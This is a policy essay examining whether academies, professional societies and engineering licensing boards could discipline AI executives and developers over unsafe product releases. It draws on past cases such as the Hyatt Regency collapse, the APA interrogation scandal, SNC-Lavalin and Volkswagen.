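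Nobody seems to have published figures on how many employees of the leading AI labs belong to these societies. ACM's *FY24 SGB Annual Report* lists only 1,207 members in its special interest group on AI in June 2024, compared with 5,067 in its group on human-computer interaction. Plenty of ACM members work on AI without joining the AI group, so these figures don't show how many AI developers belong to ACM, but they weakly suggest that AI researchers have little need of it.

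The field's publishing habits are probably part of the reason. Machine learning researchers care most about three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have their own organisers and do not require authors to belong to ACM or IEEE. Many lab researchers could therefore lose access to every ACM conference without much damage to their careers. I can only guess at the exact numbers, but members are likely to be most common among researchers who came from universities and engineers who work on chips, and rarer in the product teams that decide when to launch.

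### Academies reach more of the executives

Academies have far fewer members, but several of the most powerful people in AI are among them. The most important academy for this purpose is the US National Academy of Engineering (NAE), the sister body of the National Academy of Sciences. It had 2,534 American and 356 international members after its 2026 election, according to the Texas academy of medicine, engineering and science (TAMEST, 2026).

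The National Academy of Engineering elects people for running businesses as well as for designing things. It elected Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella in 2022 (Tesla North, *Elon Musk Elected into the National Academy of Engineering*, 2022). In 2024 it elected Nvidia's Jensen Huang for graphics chips "fueling the artificial intelligence revolution" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO recognized for high-powered GPUs and the AI revolution*). The 2025 class included Amazon's Andy Jassy, the technology chief of the chip company AMD, and a vice president of engineering in YouTube's trust and safety division (National Academy of Engineering, 2025). The YouTube vice president may well have more direct influence over how a product affects its users than most chief executives do.

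Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, became an international member in 2026 and has belonged to Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy, since 2023 (Academia Europaea). He is also a fellow of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. Google's Sundar Pichai joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 2026, according to New India Abroad's *American Academy inducts Indian diaspora leaders in 2026 class* (2026).

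Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic do not appear to belong to any major academy. The academies therefore probably cannot discipline the heads of the two companies at the centre of most arguments about releasing AI models.

| Person | Company | Known academy memberships | What losing membership would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which owns xAI; Tesla | Royal Society, National Academy of Engineering | Very little, since he says only fools care about memberships |
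| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Royal Society, Royal Academy of Engineering, National Academy of Engineering, Academia Europaea | Probably the most of anyone here, because his reputation rests on science, though he would keep his Nobel Prize |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Royal Society | Some standing with the researchers he wants to hire |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | National Academy of Engineering | Embarrassment, but no chip sales |
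| Lisa Su | AMD | National Academy of Engineering | Embarrassment, and perhaps more regret than most, as a trained electrical engineer |
| Sergey Brin | Google | National Academy of Engineering | Almost nothing, since his power comes from his shares |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | National Academy of Engineering | Awkward questions from directors and customers |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | National Academy of Engineering | Much the same as for Nadella |
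| Sundar Pichai | Google | American Academy of Arts and Sciences | A recent honour that has little to do with his job |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | None known | Nothing to lose |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | None known | Nothing to lose |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | None known | Nothing to lose |

The costs in the table are judgements, as nobody has yet run the experiment on any of these people.

Chinese labs look similar. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI have no known academy memberships, but some senior people around the industry are members. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Zhang Hongjiang chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, when the US National Academy of Engineering made him an international member, according to *美国国家工程院新增院士名单出炉* (2022). Tang Jie, a founder of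 Zhipu AI, is a fellow of both ACM and IEEE, so American societies could in principle discipline him. A Chinese academician has more to lose than a British one, because the title brings research funding and official perks. But a Chinese academy seems very unlikely to expel an AI executive against the government's wishes.

### A complaint to the engineering academy

The National Academy of Engineering's *Code of Conduct*, revised in May 2025, suits AI products better than the National Academy of Sciences' code for research. It forbids professional misconduct, which includes illegal or immoral conduct and harming a client by failing to show the skill of "the average prudent reputable member of the profession". It also requires members to act promptly to correct their "engineering products" when they detect errors in their own work.

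The chief executive in the chatbot case could reply that selling a chatbot is not a professional service, and that staff made the faulty product. The first reply is fairly strong, but the second is awkward for anyone the academy elected for leading a product. For example, it honoured Jassy for "envisioning, launching, leading, and growing" Amazon's cloud business, and an executive who accepts credit for a whole business can't easily blame its failures on staff.

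Evidence is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can complain, but the complaint must cite substantiated information that is already public, and the academy will not investigate the matter itself. Under the code, a suitable investigative report goes beyond ordinary news coverage. The Dutch judgment on Grok might qualify, but it was against two companies and did not establish what Musk had decided. The academy's Council must also determine whether the misconduct could damage the academy's mission, image or reputation. Complainants must mark their complaints "Privileged", so outsiders would probably not know if somebody had already filed one.

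An academy also gains from having powerful members. When President Trump appointed Brin, Huang and Su to his council of science advisers in early 2026, the academy publicised the appointments in *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (National Academies, 2026). Part of the academy's job is to advise the federal government, and expelling the president's own advisers would make that harder. This might encourage Council to interpret the code leniently.

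Musk has also been an Associate Fellow of a professional society, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, since 2012, according to AIAA (2022). Because AIAA focuses on aerospace, it seems poorly suited to handle a complaint about a chatbot.

Any of these people could resign before a hearing. The body would then usually be unable to punish them, and they could describe leaving as a protest. A society could discourage this by finishing the case and publishing its findings, but that would mean more work and legal risk over someone who was no longer a member.

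### Why AI staff rarely need an engineering licence

Licensing boards could deter people from leaving, but almost nobody who builds AI in the United States needs an engineering licence. Texas exempts people who work on their own employer's products, as other states typically do, under the "industrial exemption". An employee of a car manufacturer can therefore design brakes without a licence, although a consultant needs one to design a multi-storey car park for a client.

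There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A carmaker is liable if the brakes fail, can judge its own engineers, and must meet federal safety standards, so requiring a licence would add cost without obviously adding much safety. The argument is weaker for chatbots, which have no comparable federal safety standards, but the exemption applies regardless.

Abolishing the exemption would not by itself bring AI developers under the engineering boards. A board would first have to treat training or testing a model as engineering, and then it would need a suitable exam, because the software engineering exam has been discontinued. If a legislature repealed the exemption without these changes, AI companies would either employ thousands of people illegally or, more likely, argue in court that none of them were engineers.

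### How Massachusetts narrowed its exemption

On 13 September 2018, fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings in three towns in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. The cause was a mistake in the plans for a routine job by the local gas utility, Columbia Gas.

Workers were replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Regulators controlled the gas pressure using sensing lines that measured it inside the old main. The plans did not include moving those lines to the new main. When the crew shut off the old main, the pressure inside it fell, so the regulators let more gas into the new one. That gas flowed into people's homes at far too high a pressure.

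National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators blamed weak engineering management at Columbia Gas. The department responsible for the pressure regulators had not reviewed the plans, and Massachusetts exempted utilities from needing a licensed professional engineer's approval. The investigators thought that review by every relevant department and approval by a professional engineer would probably have caught the omission.

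The safety board recommended that Massachusetts end the exemption for all public utility work. The state acted within four months, but its law was narrower than the recommendation. The law, signed on 31 December 2018, requires a professional engineer to approve plans for gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. In 2019 the board asked 31 other states to end their exemptions for gas projects.

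Legislators might well treat AI the same way after a disaster, requiring a seal only for the kind of system that had failed. If a companion chatbot contributed to several deaths, for example, the resulting rule might cover only companion chatbots. That would be better than waiting for agreement on a licence for all AI work.

But gas engineers in Massachusetts already produced plans that someone could check and stamp, and the state already had licensed engineers to do it. An AI company could fairly easily produce an equivalent document with its test results and its case for release, but finding licensed people to sign it would take years.

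Also, a signature alone might not have been enough. An engineer who did not know where the sensing lines ran could have stamped the same faulty plans, so the review by the regulator department mattered at least as much. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to show the release plan to the people who handle user complaints.

### Alberta's dispute over "software engineer"

Canadian provinces restrict the title "engineer", and for a time Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, tried to enforce that restriction against software companies. It asked a court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton software company, from calling unlicensed staff "software engineers".

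Technology executives complained to the premier in 2022 that the rule made it harder to recruit, since companies elsewhere used the title freely. APEGA answered that the public associates "engineer" with a licence and a duty to put safety first. In November 2023 the judge, John Little, ruled for Jobber. He found that its staff were not practising engineering in the legal sense, and that using the title did not imply they held a licence. The provincial government introduced a bill that month to let people in software jobs call themselves engineers without a licence, and it became law in December.

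Even if APEGA had won, it would have gained very little control over software. A protected title governs what people call themselves, so Jobber could have changed "engineer" to "developer" on its website and continued the same work. A win would have had little effect on AI labs, several of which already call their researchers and engineers "members of technical staff".

The dispute also shows that a regulator can quickly lose this kind of power when it annoys an industry the government wants to attract.

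### Statisticians and others who check AI

Statisticians may be easier to reach than programmers, because much of the work of checking AI is statistics, such as deciding how many test conversations are enough, whether they resemble real use, and how to report the failures. In Britain many people with these skills belong to the Royal Statistical Society, which revised its rules in November 2025. The society says the new code applies to every fellow and has stronger guidance on integrity and on communicating statistics responsibly. A fellow who ran ten safety tests on a chatbot and published only the three it passed would have a hard time defending that under the code.

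The Royal Statistical Society's *Disciplinary Procedure* (2025) is simpler than the Royal Society's. Anyone can complain, and the society can also act on press coverage or social media posts. The Vice President for Professional Affairs reviews the evidence with at least two members of the Professional Affairs Committee and sends serious cases to a panel. The panel decides by majority, on the balance of probabilities, and can order an apology, a training course, suspension or expulsion. Expulsion needs only the committee's approval, not a vote of the fellows, so the society could remove a well-known member without a public campaign on either side.

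The fellow has 28 days to appeal and must pay a fee, which the society refunds if the appeal succeeds. No penalty takes effect until the appeal is over or the deadline has passed. An expelled fellow can apply to return after a year. The procedure has no rule for fellows who resign partway through.

The society may also send the decision to the fellow's employer. An AI company that wanted flattering test results may not care, but a government testing institute or a firm that sells independent AI testing would care a great deal, because its clients rely on its staff to be honest.

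Other societies cover part of this work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society for AI researchers, has a code of conduct based on ACM's. BCS and the Royal Statistical Society both belong to the Alliance for Data Science Professionals, which certifies data scientists. Membership and certification are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the rules can hire people who have neither.

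Accountants and actuaries are in a different position, because they need their professional standing for much of their work outside AI. If governments start to require outside checks on AI companies, some of the checkers will probably come from accountancy firms. An accountant who signed a dishonest report on a chatbot could lose the right to sign company accounts.

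## Whom academies and scientific societies have punished, and for what

Several people who run AI companies belong to academies that could expel them. The published cases of expulsion from academies and societies mostly concern sexual harassment or cheating in research. None of the cases with a stated reason involved harm from a product or a decision that the member's employer had approved.

### The published cases

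In 2019 the US National Academy of Sciences asked its roughly 2,300 members whether it should be able to expel a member, and 84% of the votes were in favour, Eos reported. Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, described the vote as "less about cleaning house" than about showing that members took the code of conduct seriously.

The table covers the published outcomes at that academy, the National Academy of Medicine and ACM, plus an older case from India.

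| Type of offence | Person | Body and year | Outcome | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | Geoffrey Marcy, astronomer | National Academy of Sciences, 2021 | Membership rescinded | University of California, Berkeley |
| Sexual harassment | Francisco Ayala, evolutionary biologist | National Academy of Sciences, 2021 | Membership rescinded | University of California, Irvine |
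| Breach of the rule on harassment and bullying | Luis Jaime Castillo Butters, archaeologist | National Academy of Sciences, 2021 | Membership rescinded, which he disputes | An outside investigation |
| Conflict of interest in editing | Jane Lubchenco, marine ecologist | National Academy of Sciences, 2022 | Five-year bar from the academy's publications, programmes and awards | The academy, whose journal had published the paper |
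| Corrupting peer review | Tao Li, computer engineer | ACM, 2021 | Membership revoked, no publishing with ACM until 2036 | Investigators working for ACM and IEEE |
| Scientific fraud | V. J. Gupta, palaeontologist | National Academy of Sciences, India, 1994 | Fellowship removed | Other palaeontologists, then the academy |
| Not stated | Eric Noji, physician | National Academy of Medicine, 2020 | Membership rescinded | Not stated |
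| Not stated | Peter Daszak, zoologist | National Academy of Medicine, 2022 | No evidence of a violation | Not stated |

In the harassment cases, the academy acted last. In 2015, BuzzFeed News revealed Berkeley's finding that Marcy had sexually harassed students in several cases between 2001 and 2010. The academy expelled him six years later, though for most of that time it had no power to do so. Marcy had already left Berkeley and Ayala had left Irvine, so the academy was taking an honour from people whose careers had largely ended. Kathryn Clancy, an anthropologist who co-wrote the academy's 2018 report on harassment, welcomed Marcy's expulsion but pointed out that the women who had given up astronomy would not get back the years they had lost.

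Castillo Butters lost his membership after a former student complained of sexual harassment. He is suing the academy for defamation, and a federal appeals court revived part of his case in May 2026, according to Justia's *U.S. D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*.

Lubchenco was a senior climate official at the White House when the academy punished her. Before taking that job, she had edited a paper for the academy's journal even though her brother-in-law was a co-author, and the journal later retracted it. Republicans in Congress had complained about her, and she accepted the sanctions for what she called an "error in judgment", UPI reported. The case is some evidence that academies are willing to punish powerful people. But the academy owned the journal and had the records, and it would have neither advantage in a case about a chatbot.

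The ACM case is the closest of these to a reckless release, at least in form. Li, a professor at the University of Florida, gave his graduate student Huixiang Chen the names of the people reviewing Chen's paper and the scores they had given it. He had Chen draft supportive comments for the reviewers, and two of them posted what he wrote. When Chen worried that the results were wrong or falsified, Li coerced him into publishing anyway. Li also lent students his reviewer login so they could download other people's confidential drafts. ACM's Council voted unanimously to expel Li, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM.

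ACM expelled Li, a supervisor, partly for pushing to publish work that a junior colleague had warned was faulty. A manager who overrules an engineer's doubts about a chatbot does something similar, but does not corrupt an ACM conference. The manager also usually has the company's approval, whereas nobody at the University of Florida had asked Li to rig peer review.

The public record leaves out most of ACM's disciplinary work. The same investigation uncovered a ring of people who colluded in reviewing one another's papers. ACM named only one of them, punished the others privately and told some of their employers, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). ACM may therefore have privately disciplined somebody over a product. But in a table of yearly complaints, its example of a typical breach of its Code of Ethics is a conflict of interest at another organisation's conference, which gives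 little reason to think that it handles many cases about dangerous software.

Eight cases are also a small sample, and the American academies adopted their codes only in 2018. Perhaps nobody has yet sent them a good complaint about a product. The rules are better evidence than these cases that such a complaint would be hard to win.

### Removal "for any other reason" in India

A society could avoid arguments about the wording of its code by giving its council complete discretion. India's science academies more or less did this. The historian Bailey describes the results in *Formal Rule by Informal Code* (2026), using council minutes and interviews with fellows.

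V. J. Gupta of Panjab University was known internationally for finding fossils in the Himalayas. In 1989 John Talent, an Australian palaeontologist, published evidence in *Nature* that much of this work was false. The university removed Gupta but reinstated him a year later.

Gupta was a fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, India, which had no code of conduct for fellows. Its regulations allowed the council to remove a fellow if "for any other reason" it thought the name should not stay on the rolls. A fellow asked for Gupta's removal in January 1993, and the council's minutes at first left out his name. A subcommittee investigated the allegations, Gupta offered no defence, and in September 1994 the council unanimously removed him for "gross scientific misconduct".

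The Indian National Science Academy, to which Gupta did not belong, had meanwhile sent an expedition to the Himalayas to check his claims. Its leader was a former president of the academy with no training in geology. Bailey thinks the academy mainly wanted to look ethical to critics abroad. Neither academy investigated accusations against several senior scientists, including former presidents. Bailey suggests that these scientists escaped inquiry because they were well connected and their cases had not embarrassed India internationally. Bailey is inferring the academies' motives, but the inference fits the pattern of who faced an inquiry.

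A clause this broad would easily cover the release of a dangerous chatbot, so an academy could punish an AI executive without a new rule. But discretion also lets the council spare people it would rather not offend. Gupta was already notorious, so expelling him did the academy very little harm, but most academies would have much more to lose by expelling a billionaire who funds research. In 1995 a group campaigning for research ethics asked the academy to write specific offences into its constitution, and the academy declined.

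### Psychologists and abusive interrogations

The best precedent for disciplining AI developers over a release their employer ordered comes from psychology. After the September 2001 attacks, psychologists took part in interrogations for the CIA and the US military. Their employer wanted the work done and had legal advice that it was lawful. James Mitchell, a psychologist under contract to the CIA, helped design its "enhanced" interrogation techniques, including waterboarding. Other psychologists advised interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp.

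Critics accused the American Psychological Association of protecting these members, and in 2014 its board hired a law firm to investigate. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015) published the results in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*.

Since 2002, the association's ethics code had allowed psychologists who could not reconcile it with "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority" to obey the authority. The association took this to include military orders, so the clause could excuse psychologists who followed them. The drafters had proposed the clause in October 2000, mainly to help psychologists who received subpoenas for their patients' records, and the investigators found that nobody had written it with torture in mind.

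The same drafters did discuss the "Nuremberg defence", the plea that one was only following orders, when they worked on a neighbouring rule about employers' demands. They worried that it might be unfair to excuse a psychologist for something an employer had directed while punishing a self-employed colleague for the same act. A computing society that excused engineers for following a manager's instructions would create this unfairness, because it would punish a freelancer for releasing a dangerous chatbot but excuse an employee of a large lab who was told to release one.

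In 2005 the association set up a task force on ethics and national security. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that association officials colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the resulting guidelines no stricter than the department wanted. The central figure was Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, who was also a Defense Department contractor and helped train the psychologists who advised interrogators.

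Behnke's office also handled complaints. He promised in public that once the association had the facts, "we will act on them", but his staff only read the documents the two sides sent in. They interviewed nobody and asked no other witnesses for records, although the rules allowed both.

The complaint against Mitchell arrived in 2005 and relied on news reports. The office had discouraged the complainant several times before she filed it. A staff member found three people called James Mitchell on the membership list but did not check whether any of them was the man in the news, though one was. The office did nothing more, and Mitchell resigned nine months later.

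A 2007 complaint against Larry James, an army colonel, alleged that psychologists under his command at Guantánamo had taken part in abusive interrogations that used isolation and disorientation. A consultant recommended closing the case because the complainant had no data showing that James had ever used isolation. The association's rules required much less at that stage, only that the alleged conduct would be unethical if proved. A complaint about an AI executive could meet the same objection, since outsiders rarely know who gave which order.

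The longest case, against an army major named John Leso, stayed open for six years. Two complaints alleged that he had set up procedures for interrogating detainees and presided over sessions in which interrogators used abusive techniques. The office waited for a state licensing board to act. When the board took no action, the office searched the internet and kept the file open in case more information became public. It never requested government records or contacted potential witnesses whom its own officials knew well. The official who recommended closing the case argued in a memo that sleep deprivation, isolation and withholding food might not be abusive, depending on their context, length and intensity. Meanwhile, the association was telling the public that its rules clearly prohibited such techniques.

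The association punished none of the three men. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the Ethics Office had put protecting psychologists above protecting the public.

Three retired military psychologists have sued for defamation over the report, and in May 2026 an appeals court in Washington sent the case back for full discovery. The defendants asked for a rehearing, with support from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026). Part of the dispute is whether the investigators misread a military guidance document from March 2005. The findings on complaints rest largely on the association's own files, emails and rules.

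The association had amended its code in 2010 so that nobody could use the clause on legal authority to justify violating human rights. After the report, its board recommended barring psychologists from interrogating people in military or intelligence custody, and set up a commission on its ethics procedures (Associations Now, 2015). The council adopted the ban that August by 157 votes to 1. A clear ban on a specific activity is much easier to enforce than a general duty to avoid harm, and a computing society could likewise prohibit, say, releasing a companion chatbot without self-harm tests.

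In 2018, however, the American Psychological Association narrowed its enforcement. It announced that it would take complaints against members "only if there is no alternative forum to hear the complaint", because it lacked the investigative powers of governments and other bodies. *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints* (Pope, 2018) explains that the military chain of command could now settle a complaint about an interrogation, and a company's human relations department could settle one about the company's own psychologist.

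Leso's file shows that the association was right about its lack of powers. But its new rule sends the hardest complaints to the institutions most likely to have approved the conduct.

### When a conference suspended Google

Societies can refuse money from companies that they cannot expel because the companies were never members. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where researchers present work on the social effects of algorithms, suspended Google as a sponsor in March 2021.

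VentureBeat reported that the decision came a little over a week after Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left in December after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Michael Ekstrand, one of FAccT's organisers, told Times Higher Education that the executive committee wanted to "pause the sponsorship relationship" while it reviewed its policy.

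The committee could move this fast because it was only ending a funding arrangement. It did not have to hold a hearing or prove that anyone had broken a code, and it ran little risk of a defamation suit.

The suspension probably encouraged others to object. In May the organisers of Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals in a joint statement and voiced concerns about keeping Google as a sponsor. But Google did not reinstate either researcher, and there is no sign that it changed a product. Suspending the sponsorship left the conference without Google's money but would barely have affected a company of that size.

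The dispute was also about how Google treated its researchers and their work. Gebru's paper appeared at FAccT that month. So even this rare sanction against an AI company was more about research than deployment.

A conference could use the same power in response to a company's dangerous chatbot. This would have more effect if several large conferences acted together and also refused the company a recruitment stand, because AI companies compete hard for researchers.

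### Who would supply the finding against an AI executive

The National Academy of Sciences requires someone else, often the member's employer, to investigate before it disciplines a member. This worked reasonably well for harassment. Marcy's university wanted to prevent the harassment of its students and had the authority to investigate whether he had harassed them.

An AI company that orders a release has no such reason to investigate. Suppose the engineer in charge of the companion chatbot gives in to her manager and approves the Friday launch with half the self-harm tests unfinished. Her employer will not find her at fault for doing what it wanted. If she instead refuses and sends the test results to a newspaper, the company may well investigate and conclude that she broke its confidentiality rules. A rule meant to keep out weak complaints would then make it easier to complain about the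 whistleblower than about whoever released the chatbot, because only the whistleblower's accuser would have a company finding to submit. The academy could still decline to punish her.

An employer's finding against a chief executive would have to come from the board of directors. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned as chief executive within five days, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Altman is not known to belong to any academy, but one that had opened a case based on the board's statement would have been embarrassed when he returned.

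That leaves courts and regulators, which usually make findings about companies rather than individuals. Many cases end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing, and a sensible company would prefer that to a public judgment naming its chief executive. The most useful finding would come from a trial about who made the decision, and Virginia's lawsuit over Grok could become such a trial.

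The complainant would also need a rule that covers the conduct. The National Academy of Medicine is better placed than the science academy because, under its code, members are expected to "conduct themselves lawfully" and follow the rules that regulate their professional practice. If a court found that a member had illegally hidden the failures of an AI tool for reading chest scans, the breach of the code would be fairly clear.

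Even a suitable finding may not lead an academy to discipline a member. Peter Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that channelled US grant money to coronavirus research in Wuhan. The medical academy cleared him in October 2022. In January 2025 the US health department barred him from federal funding for five years over EcoHealth's handling of the grant. This was a funding agency's finding about how a member ran an organisation, but the academy's list of outcomes still has only the 2022 decision. Perhaps nobody filed a new complaint, or the academy saw no breach.

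Academies could hire their own investigators, as ACM and IEEE did for the Li case, but this is expensive. ACM spent more than $125,000 on legal and investigative fees in the second half of 2022 alone. Paying investigators also would not guarantee them access to evidence. The Li investigators obtained dozens of the messages in question, and Hoffman's team could read the psychological association's emails because the association had commissioned the inquiry. But an AI company has no duty to show an academy who approved a launch.

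An easier reform would let an academy open a case against a member when a court or regulator has made a finding against the company the member runs. The academy could then ask the member in writing who approved the release and what the test results were, and publish the reply or report that there was none.

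## How licensing boards have disciplined engineers and doctors

An academy can ask a member to say who approved a release, but it cannot compel an answer. Licensing boards can usually demand documents and testimony. Some engineering boards have used their powers in cases about decisions engineers made in their ordinary work. The academies' published cases almost never involve such decisions.

### Two rods instead of one

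On the evening of 17 July 1981, the fourth-floor walkway across the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City gave way. It and the second-floor walkway directly below it fell into the crowded lobby. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately to one side, stayed up.

*Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982) traced the failure to the joints between the fourth-floor walkway's hollow steel beams and the rods that held them up. Engineers at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, had weighed pieces of the wreckage and built copies of the joints to test how much they could hold.

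In the approved drawings, each rod ran in one piece from the roof, through a fourth-floor beam and down to a second-floor beam. A nut and washer under each beam held the beam up. The lower walkway therefore hung from the rods and put no weight on the upper walkway.

The steel fabricator then prepared shop drawings, which show a workshop how to make the parts. In these drawings, the fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One connected the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other hung from that beam and held up the second-floor walkway. This was easier to assemble because nobody had to turn a nut up several metres of threaded rod.

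If each walkway had put one tonne on each of its joints, the nut under the fourth-floor beam would have had to hold one tonne in the original design and two after the change, because the lower walkway now hung from the upper one. The total weight on the roof did not change, which may be why the new design looked harmless.

The original joint had only about 60% of the strength it should have had under the city's building code. It would still have held the people on the two walkways that evening, whom Marshall and colleagues estimated at about 63. The joint as built failed under 31% of the load that a joint designed to the code should have withstood. The contractor, the architect and the structural engineer had all stamped the shop drawings as reviewed.

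### Why two engineers lost their licences

The firm responsible for the hotel's structural engineering later became G.C.E. International. Its principals, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan, both held Missouri licences, according to *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*. Gillum put his seal on the structural drawings, and Duncan ran the project under him.

Missouri's licensing board took both men before the state's Administrative Hearing Commission, where Judge James Deutsch ruled against them in November 1985. He found that Duncan had been grossly negligent in designing the joint and reviewing the shop drawings, and had misled the architects about whether the two-rod arrangement was acceptable. He also found that Gillum had sealed the drawings without making sure the design was sound. The board revoked both licences, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

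The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design the connections. That might have been a decent defence under the customary care standard that Sharma wants for AI engineers. It failed here because Missouri law made the engineer who sealed the plans personally responsible for them, no matter who did the detailed work.

Prosecutors never charged either man with a crime, so the board punished conduct that would otherwise have led only to lawsuits. The case also affected Gillum's registration in other states. In 1988 he surrendered his Wisconsin registration, and the Wisconsin Examining Board of Architects, Professional Engineers, Designers, and Land Surveyors (1988) ordered that he could not reapply without its permission. If it refused, he would not be entitled to a hearing.

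### A junior engineer at Mount Polley

In 2014, a dam failed at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia. An independent panel blamed the design, which did not allow for a weak layer of clay under the dam. The province's engineering regulator eventually disciplined three people from AMEC, an engineering firm that had worked on the dam.

Stephen Rice was AMEC's most senior engineer on the project. He allowed Laura Fidel, who had little experience designing embankments, to act as engineer of record, the person formally responsible for the design. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Mount Polley*, the disciplinary panel also found that he had failed in his job of reviewing the work and had not made sure that anybody was monitoring the dam closely enough.

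The regulator fined Rice $25,000 (all Canadian sums here are in Canadian dollars), and he agreed to pay $107,500 towards its legal costs, according to BIV's *Engineer fined over Mount Polley mine disaster*. He had resigned his licence in January 2018, but the regulator, unlike most academies, can discipline people after they leave, as Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2020) points out. The regulator suspended Fidel for two months, according to Environmental Science & Engineering Magazine's *Three BC engineers reprimanded over Mount Polley tailings disaster* (2022). The third engineer, Todd Martin, settled his case in March 2022, more than seven and a half years after the dam broke.

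These are light penalties for such a large spill. The law at the time capped fines at $25,000, and BIV's *Third engineer disciplined Mount Polley tailings dam failure* (2022) reports that the province's new act raised the limit to $100,000 for individuals and $250,000 for firms. The criminal process was even slower, and authorities did not announce charges against the mine's owner and the engineering firm until December 2024.

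AMEC more or less put an engineer in charge who was too junior. The regulator disciplined her, but reassuringly it also disciplined Rice, her senior colleague, for putting her in that position, and fined him the maximum. An AI board would need the same power over a manager who assigns a launch approval to someone too junior.

### Quebec's engineering executives

Rice was senior but did not run his company. Quebec's licensing body, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, has disciplined several people who ran companies, including two former heads of the large engineering firm SNC-Lavalin.

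Jacques Lamarre led SNC-Lavalin for 13 years. In August 2025, after a 19-day hearing, the disciplinary council of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec found him guilty on six counts covering 2001 to 2009 (*Ingénieurs (Ordre professionnel des) c. Lamarre*, 2025). One count concerned about $2 million that the company spent in 2008 on a visit to Canada by Saadi Gaddafi, a son of the Libyan dictator, in the hope of winning contracts. Most of the money went on security guards, travel and hotels. Other counts concerned payments to Gaddafi through a fictitious agent and illegal funding of political parties in Quebec.

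The charges did not require proof that Lamarre had ordered all this. Several alleged, alternatively, that he had tolerated the payments or must have known about them. Two counts concerned only omissions, such as failing to check that staff followed the company's bidding rules. The council treated running an engineering firm as part of practising engineering, so he could not defend himself by saying he had acted as a businessman.

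The council revoked Jacques Lamarre's licence in December 2025 and fined him $75,000. He was 82 and had already resigned from the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, so the revocation had no practical effect on his work. It probably still hurt, because he had been on the order's roll since 1966. In *Jacques Lamarre comments on the decision of the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec*, he maintained that he had always believed he was acting in the company's best interests and said he would not appeal.

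His successor, Pierre Duhaime, paid $25,000 in fines over the bidding for a Montreal hospital in 2009 and promised never to practise again, according to Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2023). Less senior people at the firm fared differently:

- Michel Labbé, a regional vice-president, lost his licence for 20 months for helping to share out Quebec City's contracts among supposed competitors (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Contract sharing scheme in Quebec City* (2018)).
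- Yves Cadotte, a vice-president for business development, was liable for $30,000 over similar schemes in Montreal and Longueuil (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Contract sharing scheme* (2020)).

Labbé's penalty was arguably the harshest of the four, because a 20-month ban matters most to somebody who is still working.

The Lamarre decision also lists five executives of SNC-Lavalin's rivals, including the presidents of Dessau, Cima+ and SM. All five paid between $50,000 and $100,000 and lost or permanently gave up their licences. Pierre Shoiry, the chief executive of Genivar, was fined $75,000 for failing to put controls in place while his firm took part in contract-sharing and illegal party funding.

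So professional discipline can reach the leaders of a large company, at least when they are engineers. But bribery and bid-rigging are plainly wrong, and the council could punish them without deciding any difficult technical question. The state had also acted against the company first. SNC-Lavalin pleaded guilty to fraud in 2019, six years before the order's verdict on Lamarre, and was fined $280 million, according to Probe International's *Quebec engineering body finds former SNC-Lavalin CEO guilty on multiple counts* (2025).

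### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen's diesel engineers made a decision at least as dishonest as any in Quebec, but the industrial exemption meant they did not need personal licences for their work in the United States. Their software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some models produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. Volkswagen put the software in about 11 million cars before regulators exposed it in September 2015.

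No engineering board appears to have disciplined anyone for the Volkswagen emissions fraud, but criminal courts punished several of the people involved. In 2017 an American judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled regulators, to seven years. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. A German court convicted four more former managers and engineers in May 2025 and gave two of them prison sentences. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the fraud becoming public, but his trial did not begin until 2024 and soon stopped because of his health.

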